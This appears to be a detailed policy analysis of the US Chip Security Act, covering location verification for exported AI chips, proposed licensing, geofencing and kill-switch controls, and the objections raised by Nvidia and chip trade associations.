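| Within 2 years, then annually for 3 years | Review newly developed mechanisms and recommend changes to export controls |
| Within 2 years of completing the assessment | Require any further mechanisms it had found appropriate |
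| No deadline, at its discretion | Check the location and ownership of exported chips, and keep a record of them |

The bill defines covered chips by their codes in the government's list of controlled goods. Codes 3A090 and 3A001.z cover advanced chips, while 4A090 and 4A003.z cover computers that contain them, so a server counts as well as the chip inside it. Any codes that later replaced these would also count. The location verification requirement would apply to exports to any country, including Germany as well as Malaysia, but not to chips sold and used inside the United States.

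Within 180 days, Commerce would have to require that every covered product be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it was exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred to a new user within a country. Someone reselling older chips abroad could therefore have had to add the feature first. The mechanisms had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so Commerce could not wait for a new generation of hardware.

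The bill did not specify those techniques. It defined a chip security mechanism as one that used software, firmware or hardware, or as "a physical security mechanism", which excludes very little. The Foundation for American Innovation read this as leaving companies free to choose, possibly even to use on-site inspections. That reading is generous, since it is hard to see how a chip could be outfitted with an inspection. A later draft settled the question by listing audits as an option.

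**The duty to report.** Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export covered chips would have to tell BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" of any of the following:

- The chip was somewhere other than the location in the licence application.
- It had gone to a different user.
- Someone had tampered with it or tried to, including by faking its location.

This would have changed the incentives that CNAS described in its June 2025 paper. Because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, a company has reason to do only minimal checks on its customers. The bill did not require exporters to investigate customers generally, but an exporter that received the results of location checks would find it harder to remain ignorant. However, the duty it did impose refers to what the exporter wrote in a licence application, so it would apparently not have covered sales that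 needed no licence.

The bill allowed, but did not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. Commerce could also make licence holders supply the information. This resembles the registry that Shavit and Baker had suggested. IAPS had recommended combining such a registry with location checks, because it would make faking locations on a large scale harder and more expensive.

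The most open-ended provision was the one-year assessment. Commerce would examine ways to prevent tampering, verify a chip's workload (what it is computing) and "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. For each method, it would analyse the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of new vulnerabilities, and the cost to an adversary of defeating it at scale.

If the Commerce Department judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them on exported chips within two years, without a further vote in Congress. Companies willing to accept location checks therefore also had to consider what further requirements might follow. The bill offered some reassurance on privacy by directing Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when implementing the later requirements.

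In the Senate version, the assessment would be coordinated with the Secretary of Defense, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office (*Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, 2025). His office said the timetable for further mechanisms is longer because companies need years to develop a new generation of chips.

### What the sponsors wanted

The sponsors' joint announcement, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), presents the bill as a response to reports of smuggled chips powering state-controlled AI projects in China. Huizenga spoke of keeping America's technological advantage. Before the bill appeared, Krishnamoorthi was more tentative, calling on-chip location verification "one creative solution we should explore".

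Cotton also made a commercial argument, that better security would let the United States "expand access to U.S. technology" safely. The bill's statement of purpose makes a similar case, that if location checks help detect smuggling, the government can make export controls more flexible and allow larger shipments to partner countries. Commerce was to recommend in its annual reports where to loosen the rules for chips with approved mechanisms. CNAS had proposed a similar bargain in 2024, but under its plan chip companies would have been promised market access in return for the engineering. The bill imposed the requirement first and called only for recommendations about access.

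Foster came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, warning that China might use large arrays of chips to design weapons or work on artificial general intelligence, "which is as immediate as nuclear technology". But Foster too argued for keeping chips from China, and did not present the bill as a step towards an agreement with it.

### Location checks as a tool for agreements

Some safety researchers were drawn to the idea in large part because it could support an agreement to limit AI development. O'Gara and colleagues describe the problem as a security dilemma. If each side suspects the other of secretly breaking a limit on AI development, each has a reason to race ahead, even if both would prefer to slow down. Evidence that the other side is complying would weaken that reason.

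If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, they would first have to account for the chips, which is feasible because so few factories make them. A registry would list where each chip was supposed to be, and location checks would test the entries. Thousands of missing chips might point to an undeclared data centre. Inspectors would also need workload verification to tell whether a declared data centre was complying with the cap, because a chip responds to a ping the same way whatever it is computing.

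Checking for smuggling is much easier than verifying an agreement with China, because the checks only need to show that a chip is outside China, and the United States can impose them on exporters without Chinese consent. An agreement would require both governments to accept checks on chips in their own territory, including chips China designed itself, and to trust the servers running the checks. A network that Washington built to enforce its export controls might be a poor basis for that trust, but working technology would at least give negotiators something to adapt. CNAS argued in 2024 that on-chip mechanisms could give governments a wider range of agreements to consider.

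O'Gara and colleagues also see a possible conflict between the two purposes. If monitoring became reliable enough, there would be less need to withhold chips from rivals. They concede that governments might demand extremely high confidence in the monitoring before giving up export controls, and would probably want to keep other defences too.

The May 2025 bill did not mention international agreements on AI. But its assessment included workload verification, and Commerce could consider mechanisms that served any suitable "national security or foreign policy objective", which is broad enough to cover a treaty. Nothing in the text shows that the sponsors had a treaty in mind. The two groups could support the same first step without agreeing on this, because both wanted to know where the chips were.

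In July 2025, while the bill was before Congress, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) published *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report on the larger question of how countries might verify agreements. Onni Aarne, whom IAPS lists as an expert on location verification, was a co-author.

### The advocacy groups behind the bill

Groups with quite different interests endorsed the bill, mostly using the same arguments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund based its endorsement on smuggling and the use of diverted chips in Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs, rather than on catastrophic risks from AI or the need for cooperation. The group may have chosen these arguments to appeal to a Congress worried about China, or it may consider these problems the most urgent. Either way, the endorsement is consistent with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which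 had recommended nonproliferation and competition alongside deterrence.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which wants American AI technology to spread quickly around the world, endorsed the bill on 18 July 2025, arguing that the United States could export more aggressively if it was confident that chips reached their intended buyers. National security organisations continued to support the bill in 2026. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it that March. Dorsey (2026) made the case for it at the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

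The American Security Fund published its argument for the bill in February 2026 with GeoComply, a company that sells location checks and so has a commercial interest in the bill.

Funders with an interest in AI safety also supported the research. CNAS's June 2025 paper acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has financed much of the AI safety field, and is part of a CNAS project partly about catastrophic AI failures. CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control and does not lobby. The funding helps explain why people were studying chip location before Congress took an interest, but it is not evidence of whether their estimates of smuggling were right.

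### The AI Action Plan

The government could also require location checks without a new law. The June 2025 CNAS paper suggested that BIS could use its existing licensing powers to make foreign owners prove periodically that their chips were not in China, as a condition of importing them. That would have been quicker than passing a bill, but the administration had to be willing to do it.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Transformer, the White House told the government to look into using location checks, including ones that chips could already perform, to make sure that advanced AI chips were not in "countries of concern". The White House thus accepted the purpose and general method of the Chip Security Act, but it set no deadline for exporters and did not call for a mandate.

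Supporters of the bill still drew on the passage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, confirmed that the administration was actively exploring the idea. Huizenga later said the bill "directly supports" the plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

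Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment was less sure that the administration's interest would last. Winter-Levy told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer". In the same month as the Action Plan, Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 to China again.

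## Which stronger on-chip controls were proposed, and why did the bill leave them out?

A chip that fails a location check keeps working until somebody finds it. Researchers had proposed going further with on-chip controls, functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that report on its use or limit it. Representative Foster wanted the bill to include one of them. Stronger controls give an outsider more power over a chip that someone else has bought. The Chip Security Act as introduced required only location verification and directed the Commerce Department to study the other controls. Two months later, its drafters removed the most contentious items from the study too.

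### Proving what a chip has computed

Workload verification lets a chip prove what it has been doing. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the simplest level, a meter inside the chip counts its operations, and the chip signs the total with its secret key. The next level uses patterns, such as how steadily the chips run and how they exchange data, to tell AI training from other work. The most detailed level would prove particular facts to an outsider, such as that a developer had run a certain safety test, without revealing the customer's code or data.

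A rented server in Singapore passes a location check whatever it is computing. Even the simplest level, a count of the server's operations, could suggest that a customer had trained a very large model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count would not identify the customer, though, and customers could disguise their work by adding irrelevant computation or by spreading a training run across several data centres.

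O'Gara and colleagues also describe limits on how many chips can work together. The largest training runs use more than 100,000 chips with fast connections between them, so a chip that can join only a small group is much less useful for frontier AI. One version fixes the group at the factory. In another, the chips check one another's identities and refuse connections above a cap, which a regulator can raise or lower after the sale. Someone who compromised a few chips could use them to link groups, and better methods for training over slow connections would weaken both versions.

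### Requiring a renewable licence

Under a licensing scheme, a chip runs only while it has current permission. This digital licence is separate from the export licence that BIS gives a seller. James Petrie's design, which O'Gara and colleagues summarise, works as follows:

1. The licence provider issues a signed file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and allows a certain amount of computation.
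2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that its owner cannot change. It also checks that the file names the right chip and that the licence is new, so owners cannot forge, share or reuse licences.
3. A meter tracks the chip's work, for instance by counting clock cycles.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

A smuggled chip would therefore lose its value even if no investigator found it. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock extra functions on chips its customers own. But an AI chip's licence would have to withstand much more determined attackers, because cracking it would get them a restricted chip working in China rather than a few extra features.

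### Geofencing and remote disabling

Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside permitted places. Either the chip determines its own location, or a regulator does so and withholds permission to run. Geofencing could stop a diverted chip within hours, whereas a chip controlled only by a licence might keep running for months until the licence expires.

Ping-based checks are poorly suited to geofencing, because a slow reply may mean either that a chip has been diverted or that the connection is congested. A false alarm could shut down an honest customer's data centre, whereas in a system that only reports locations it would waste some of an investigator's time. Designers could let chips keep running when their location was uncertain, but then a smuggler could keep diverted chips running by delaying the replies.

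A geofence with fixed borders gives an outsider less discretion than a licence, which the issuer can refuse for any reason. But if someone can redraw the borders after the sale, they can stop every chip in a country at once.

A kill switch is the most far-reaching control because it lets someone disable a chip remotely at any time. It would be weak against smugglers, who could keep the chip offline so that the command never arrived. Chips in honest customers' connected data centres would be much easier to disable. A licence works better against smuggling because a chip that receives no renewal message eventually stops working.

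The table compares what each control would do about a smuggled chip that its new owner keeps offline, and what the control would need.

| Control | Effect on a smuggled chip kept offline | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | Chip goes missing from the records | Software or firmware on current Nvidia chips |
| Workload verification | No new proofs arrive | Tamper-resistant meters and a protected area for measurements |
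| Renewable licence | Chip runs until the licence expires | Secure memory, a trusted meter or clock, and a lock the owner cannot bypass |
| Geofencing | Chip stops only if it needs regular proof of location | The parts of a licence, plus reliable location data |
| Remote disabling | Chip keeps running | A shut-off function and a connection the owner cannot block |

Some of this hardware already exists. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 can encrypt its traffic with the server's CPU, but they think securing work spread over many GPUs would probably also require encrypting the fast links between them. They warn that significant changes to a chip's design could take several years to reach production, while manufacturers keep selling chips without the new features. CNAS similarly estimated 18 months to four years.

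### Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from booting

Foster originally wanted the Commerce Department to write rules on both tracking and start-up within six months, according to Reuters, but the bill as introduced required only tracking.

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Foster (2025) explained how the start-up restriction might work. Each chip would hold a licence that its owner renewed about every six months. At start-up, the chip would check a trusted timer and would not boot if the licence had expired. Foster said that Nvidia's GPU modules already contained such a timer.

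Petrie's design limits computation, whereas Foster's limits time, which is simpler to explain and possibly to build. But if the chip checks its licence only at start-up, as in Foster's example, an owner could avoid the check by never restarting it. The design must also prevent the owner from bypassing the boot process. Foster had found references in Nvidia's public documents to a debug mode that seemed to allow such a bypass, and had not fully resolved the problem. The chips would also have to stop anyone from reinstalling older, weaker firmware.

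Foster's proposed location check was stricter than the country-level checks that most supporters described. A trusted device inside the data centre would ping every GPU there, and each GPU would have to answer within 10 microseconds. Light can travel only 3 km in that time, so for the signal to make the round trip, the GPU would have to be within about a mile of the device. Foster suggested that the device could be a locked-down iPhone, with its own position confirmed by satellite.

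To show why location was not enough, Foster cited a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia had inspected and found in order, but which was empty within a couple of weeks. A location check might have revealed that the chips were gone, but they would still have worked wherever they went. A boot lock would have stopped them from working once someone restarted them after the licence expired.

Foster also wanted to use the licences to govern AI internationally, which went well beyond the sponsors' joint case for the bill. Owners of large clusters would probably have to report how they used them, and regulators could enforce that duty when licences came up for renewal, even against a powerful American owner such as Elon Musk. AI safety conferences could then negotiate the conditions for a licence, which Foster called the "endgame". The six or eight democracies that control essential parts of the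 chip supply chain would share responsibility, and the plan did not depend on an agreement with China.

Foster said the bill had "a study but not a mandate" for time-limited licensing. The text AGORA reproduces went further. After the study, Commerce would have had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate, which could have included a boot lock.

Technical readiness was probably one reason the sponsors left the boot lock out of the first mandate, though there is little public evidence of their reasoning. Reuters described the lock as more complex than location verification, and Foster spoke only of beginning discussions about both. The bill set a 180-day deadline and required techniques that were already feasible. Those terms would have suited a software ping much better than a lock that had to withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

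Politics probably mattered as well. Foster described winning support for detecting smuggling as "like pushing on an open door", and joked that he and Senator Cotton agreed on almost nothing. Both could support location checks, but a boot lock was harder to present as harmless. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* called the lock "a kill switch of sorts".

### What the rule of construction does

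The House Rules Committee's copy of a July 2025 draft shows two topics struck from Commerce's study, workload verification and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. It also shows a new rule of construction, which is a provision on how officials and courts should interpret the rest of a law. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a clean text from that August, contains both changes.

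Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered that June for the annual defence bill, keeps the rule with slightly different wording. Nothing in the provision may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster's boot lock would almost certainly count as such a mechanism. The rule applies equally to location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. This makes location checks easier to adopt, but it also means Congress would not be ordering the stronger key storage that could make them harder to cheat.

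Under the rule, Commerce could not claim that Congress had ordered it to mandate kill switches, and nobody could use the law to force it to do so. But a law that does not direct an official to do something does not necessarily forbid it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund therefore overstates the protection when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, as does FDD Action when it says that the rule "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips work.

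The difference matters more in the 2026 text. The August 2025 text required Commerce to mandate any enhancements its study identified, and the rule kept that duty from extending to kill switches. Under the 2026 amendment, Commerce "may" require enhancements it considers appropriate, but doesn't have to, so a rule about what Congress directs does little to limit its power. A chip company could reasonably argue that Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches if it meant to let Commerce require them, but an outright prohibition would have settled the matter.

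The 2026 amendment also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. CNAS had suggested using BIS's existing licensing powers to require proof of location, and a future administration might try to require geofencing the same way. Companies could have difficulty challenging this in court, because the amendment applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

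### The clause on further mechanisms

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the original study could lead to kill switches. It cited the instruction to examine ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips, and proposals for such controls from CNAS and RAND, another think tank. RAND's report had described renewable licences and limits on connecting chips. The objection was well founded, since Foster openly hoped the study would lead to licensing.

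Deleting the two items answered only part of the objection. The 2026 amendment still requires Commerce to examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A boot lock can prevent unauthorised use, whereas a location report can only reveal it, so Commerce could study a boot lock under this wording and might later argue that it was an appropriate enhancement.

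Other changes make a kill switch less likely. The 2025 versions let Commerce consider enhancements that served any suitable national security or foreign policy objective. The 2026 version has a narrower list of purposes, which focuses on export compliance, detecting diversion and identifying smugglers' intermediaries, but also includes protecting US technology leadership and responding to industry's concerns. Commerce would have to consult the public and assess whether each method might slow chips down or create new vulnerabilities. That process would make a kill switch hard to justify, but an administration determined to have one could find some support in the text.

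### Whether a chip should enforce the rules itself

Supporters of on-chip enforcement can argue that location reports help only if BIS can act on them. BIS already has more leads than it can handle, and its officers cannot seize a chip in Shenzhen even if they know it is there. A lock that disables the chip would reduce what a smuggler could charge for it. Suppose a chip would otherwise be useful for four years but stops working when its six-month licence expires. A buyer in China would get at most an eighth of that use, and smuggling might become unprofitable without BIS opening a case.

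This depends on no one finding a way to bypass the lock. A smuggler may have to extract a separate key from every chip to fake location reports on a large scale, but a flaw in the boot software could unlock every chip of the same model. The better the lock kept chips from being used in China, the more a Chinese buyer would pay for a way around it.

The case against on-chip enforcement is that it could also disable lawful users' chips. American hospitals and allied governments would use the same chips as the smugglers' customers. Their chips could stop working if the licensing service failed or an attacker blocked it for long enough. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who gained control of a shut-off function could disable chips in critical infrastructure and put lives at risk. Location reporting can also have security flaws, but it does not require a shut-off function.

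A foreign buyer would also have to trust whoever issued the licences. The US government might refuse renewals during a trade dispute, and an owner in Riyadh or Berlin could do little about it. Nvidia has promised "no kill switches" in its chips, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, though it supports the bill, says it does not want them either.

Foster recognised that other democracies would not accept President Trump alone deciding whose chips could run. The proposed solution was to split the signing key among six countries, any four of which could issue a licence together. Licensing could then continue without two of the countries, and a thief would need to steal four parts of the key. But any three countries could block all renewals by refusing to sign, and splitting the key would not fix a software flaw shared by every chip.

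Leaving these controls out was the better choice for a first law, because the locks were not ready and a failure would have harmed innocent customers. Better engineering could eventually make a lock much harder for smugglers and hackers to defeat, but it would also make the lock harder for an honest owner to bypass if the issuer refused to renew the licence. Buyers would therefore still have a reason for distrust.

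## Why did Nvidia and the chip industry oppose a mandate?

Nvidia and the main chip trade associations condemned smuggling but opposed a law requiring location checks. The associations argued mainly that the technology was unproven, while Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, attacked kill switches, which the bill did not require. Seven trade associations wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which was considering the bill, on 21 July 2025. Nvidia published Reber's post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, about two weeks later. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), one of the seven, issued its own statement against the bill in early March 2026.

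### Nvidia's denial that smuggling was happening

In May 2025, as the bill was introduced, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that its AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025). If Huang was right, the bill would burden every exporter unnecessarily. The trade associations did not go that far, but they wanted Congress to establish the scope of the problem before requiring any technology.

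Opponents had a point that the scale of smuggling was uncertain. The CNAS estimate published the month before ranged from 10,000 smuggled chips to several hundred thousand. But that uncertainty is an odd reason to reject location checks, which are one of the few ways to reduce it.

Huang has since abandoned the denial. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Huang admitted, after 11 hours of questioning by House lawmakers, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having misled investors and the public. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed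 that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, was not diverting chips.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, weeks after the "no evidence" remark. According to Mollman, Huang told the senators that inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had raised concerns because the company seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the hardware. This doesn't prove smuggling, which Megaspeed denies. But it does show that a seller can learn little from an inspection if the customer won't cooperate, which is an argument for a check that runs on the chip itself.

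In his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. Nvidia can no longer object that smuggling isn't a problem, but its other objections still apply, because a mandate could be a bad remedy even though smuggling is real.

### Untested technology

The associations' best argument was that no one had validated location checks at global scale, against adversaries, or for reliability and security. They argued that a demonstration in a controlled setting is weak evidence of how the checks would work on tens of millions of chips and servers in other people's data centres. They asked Congress to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, review the technology first, and called technology requirements in law "a tool of last resort".

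The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was a Catch-22, because the associations opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as evidence that the checks would not work. The criticism is fair about scale, since only a large deployment can fully show how the checks behave on millions of chips. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks the location of AI chips across its data centres. This is some evidence that tracking works when the chips' owner cooperates, but a smuggler would try to hide them.

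The Catch-22 reply does not work for adversarial testing, because even without a mandate, hired attackers could spend a few months trying to fake the location of a few hundred chips. The H100 demonstration was not such a test, and the associations were right to want one.

How much testing a mandate needs depends on what happens when a check fails. If a smuggler fakes a location report, investigators miss a diversion that they would probably have missed without the check. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fake than checks built into tamper-proof hardware, but expects them to deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. This is a reasonable argument for starting with an imperfect check. It is weaker if the government also loosens export rules because the checks are in place, as the bill's sponsors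 hoped, since more chips would then go to risky places under checks that nobody had seriously tried to fool.

The associations also said that the bill assumed reliable internet connections, which many data centres deliberately lack. The House Rules Committee's copy of a draft dated 15 July, six days before the letter, already addressed this by accepting on-site audits or certification by a US-headquartered company that it still securely controlled its chips. The associations may not have seen that draft.

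Congress has only partly met the request for a prior review. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment requires consultation with experts in fields such as hardware security and privacy, whose feedback is meant to ensure that the mechanisms are effective and scalable. The Commerce Department would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment. Consultation need not include having experts attack the system to test it, but the department could order such a test without a further law because NIST is part of it.

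In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), called the mechanisms "potentially infeasible". By March 2026, that claim was hard to defend for Nvidia's chips. AI Frontiers reported that Nvidia had acknowledged in 2025 that a system for sending limited location data was technically feasible, and the company announced its own location technology that December. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Nvidia representatives had also privately told Representative Foster that the company could comply. SIA represents many other companies, some of which may have less suitable hardware, but Neuffer's statement did not give an example.

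### A deadline shorter than a design cycle

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, according to Transformer. If the checks needed new circuits, chipmakers could not meet the deadline, because they would have long since finalised the designs of the chips they planned to sell that year.

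Nvidia's recent chips already have the circuits that a ping-based check needs. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need to issue a firmware update. "I don't think it would be that much work for them to do," he said. The bill was also limited to techniques that were already feasible, which would have made it hard for Commerce to demand a redesign.

Still, the 180-day deadline was tight. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months, which would use the whole period. Companies also would not have known what Commerce would accept until it had written the rule. A one-year deadline would have been much easier to defend. The design-cycle objection is decisive for a boot lock or another tamper-resistant control, since even optimistic estimates for such hardware start at about 18 months.

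### Kill switches and "optional" software

Reber's post is the most quoted statement of Nvidia's position. It begins by listing uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Reber then argues that a built-in way to disable the chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

The argument's main technical point is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not expose the whole system. A kill switch bypasses those layers by design, because anyone who can produce a valid shut-off command can disable any chip. Reber contrasts this with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry hurried to fix once researchers had found them. A kill-switch mandate would instead require companies to build in a weakness and keep it there.

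This is a strong argument against kill switches, but almost none of it applies to location checks based on a timed reply. The chip answers a ping by signing a random number and keeps working. An attacker who took over a landmark server could learn roughly where chips were or give regulators false readings, but could not use the protocol to turn off a scanner.

Reber never mentions location checks in the post, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* described it as a call to drop proposals for both tracking and disabling features. The misreading is understandable, because Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese a week after Chinese regulators had summoned it over "tracking and positioning" in its H20 chips, and while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported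 Chips* (2025) was more careful, noting that the bill would require location verification but not kill switches. Nvidia still had some reason to worry, because the bill as introduced required Commerce to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips.

Supporters of the bill often quote a passage of the post in which Reber rejects the comparison between a GPU kill switch and a phone's "find my phone" feature because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses this sentence to argue that Nvidia has accepted the principle of location software. But its quotation leaves out the word "optional", and a check required by law is not optional, even if it runs as ordinary software that the owner can inspect.

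Reber thus approves of software that customers choose and condemns hardware that outsiders control. A mandatory software check would work like the software he approves of, but the customer would have no say in it, as with the hardware. An owner with complete control of the software could also switch it off, and the only warning would be the missing replies.

### Whether a timed reply adds an attack surface

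The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the fullest case that location checks would enlarge a system's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in. It worries that attackers could exploit a flaw to find chips in military, government and other sensitive systems. The bill covered only exports, but the center points out that companies sell the same chips in the United States. It also worries that the mechanism could let attackers in to disrupt the chips themselves. Older chips would be a particular problem, since owners often keep hardware running after its maker stops fixing it.

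In the blog post *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, the software engineer Alec Muffett raised the possibility of attacks like Salt Typhoon's. Salt Typhoon is a group of Chinese hackers who broke into US phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The comparison is useful because the government had required phone companies to make wiretapping possible, and a foreign state then took advantage of it.

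Supporters reply that a location check would add very little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check would extend the attestation functions that Nvidia already sells, run separately from customers' work and introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that software experts also think Nvidia could build location verification without compromising security.

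The fund's wording allows for the possibility of new software vulnerabilities. Attackers can probe any program that accepts messages from outside. Engineers can't eliminate this risk, but they can keep it small by giving the program no power over the rest of the machine, or by having the data centre contact the landmark instead of waiting for a message.

Stored location records are probably the more valuable target. The fund says companies would keep the data unless they had a diversion to report, but the bill as introduced allowed the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported chip was and who was using it. Foreign intelligence services would want that list, and a data breach at Commerce could expose it even if the software on the chips were flawless. A mandate that left the records with companies would avoid creating a central list, but it would be harder for BIS to notice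 patterns across sellers.

### The Clipper chip

Reber and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compare current proposals to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and other communications. The government would keep copies of the encryption keys, an arrangement called key escrow. Every encrypted call carried a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which officials could use with those keys to decrypt the call.

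In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a serious flaw in the Clipper chip's design. Buyers showed little interest, and the center says only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Political support also collapsed, and the case has been a standard warning against government backdoors ever since.

The flaw Blaze found let Clipper users keep the government out, but the center wrongly describes it as letting unauthorised people in through the backdoor. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to tell whether an access field was genuine. A user could try random fields until one passed, which would take tens of thousands of attempts, and then hold an encrypted conversation that officials could not read. Clipper is therefore at least as good a warning about evasion as about break-ins. Blaze, an outside researcher, discovered the flaw soon after the government announced the system,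 and the associations could have used that history to support their demand for adversarial testing.

The comparison with Clipper is a poor argument that checking a chip's location by timing its replies would create a backdoor. Clipper gave officials access to what people said, using the government's copies of secret keys. A location ping carries none of the customer's data, and the landmark server needs only the chip's public key, which can't be used to impersonate the chip or decrypt its work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that Clipper was new hardware with a secret algorithm, while a location check could be a published software update.

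The Clipper comparison fits licensing schemes much better, because someone outside the chip has to hold a secret key that controls whether it runs. The government planned to split each Clipper key between two agencies so that neither could misuse it alone. Foster's proposal to split a licence-signing key among six countries is a more elaborate version of the same safeguard.

### Objections to any mandate

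Some of the industry's objections would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, made this case most clearly in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published shortly before the House committee took up the bill. Flynn accepted that companies might have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argued that a government mandate would give foreign buyers the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. Flynn also complained that the bill's latest version raised the possibility of requiring workload verification, which drafts from the previous summer had dropped.

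A voluntary system would avoid some of that suspicion, but the sellers with most to gain from ignoring diversion would be the least likely to adopt it, and smugglers could choose to buy from them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A mandate would apply to every US exporter, so these sellers could not opt out.

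The associations also objected to "burdensome notification and reporting requirements" for licence holders. Whatever the verification method, someone at the company has to investigate each slow reply or failed audit, decide whether it is credible evidence of diversion, and accept the legal risk of being wrong. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that chips would need extra components, more power and more processing. That might be true of new hardware, but signing a short message several times a day should have no noticeable effect on a chip that performs trillions of calculations per second.

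The associations also noted that the bill would not stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad, through cloud rental or other means. They cited press reports of Chinese AI companies flying suitcases full of hard drives to other countries to get around the controls.

They preferred to give BIS more money and staff first, and Flynn proposed the same thing eight months later. This objection to a mandate has held up better than the others, given the bureau's backlog of leads. But Congress can fund inspectors and require location checks in the same year.

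### Divisions within the industry

The trade associations' statements are not fully independent of Nvidia's position. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, a longtime SIA board member, helped direct lobbying at SIA. That lobbying was part of a nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. The sum covers much more than the Chip Security Act, and nobody has published a figure for the bill alone. Nvidia's lobbying disclosures list the bill, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying in Congress, but the listing does not show what Nvidia asked for.

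AMD and Intel are also SIA members and seem to have left the public argument to the association. AMD sells AI chips that the bill would cover, but it has a much smaller share of the market than Nvidia, so it could stay silent and let Nvidia take the criticism. Its silence does not show that it agrees with everything in SIA's statement.

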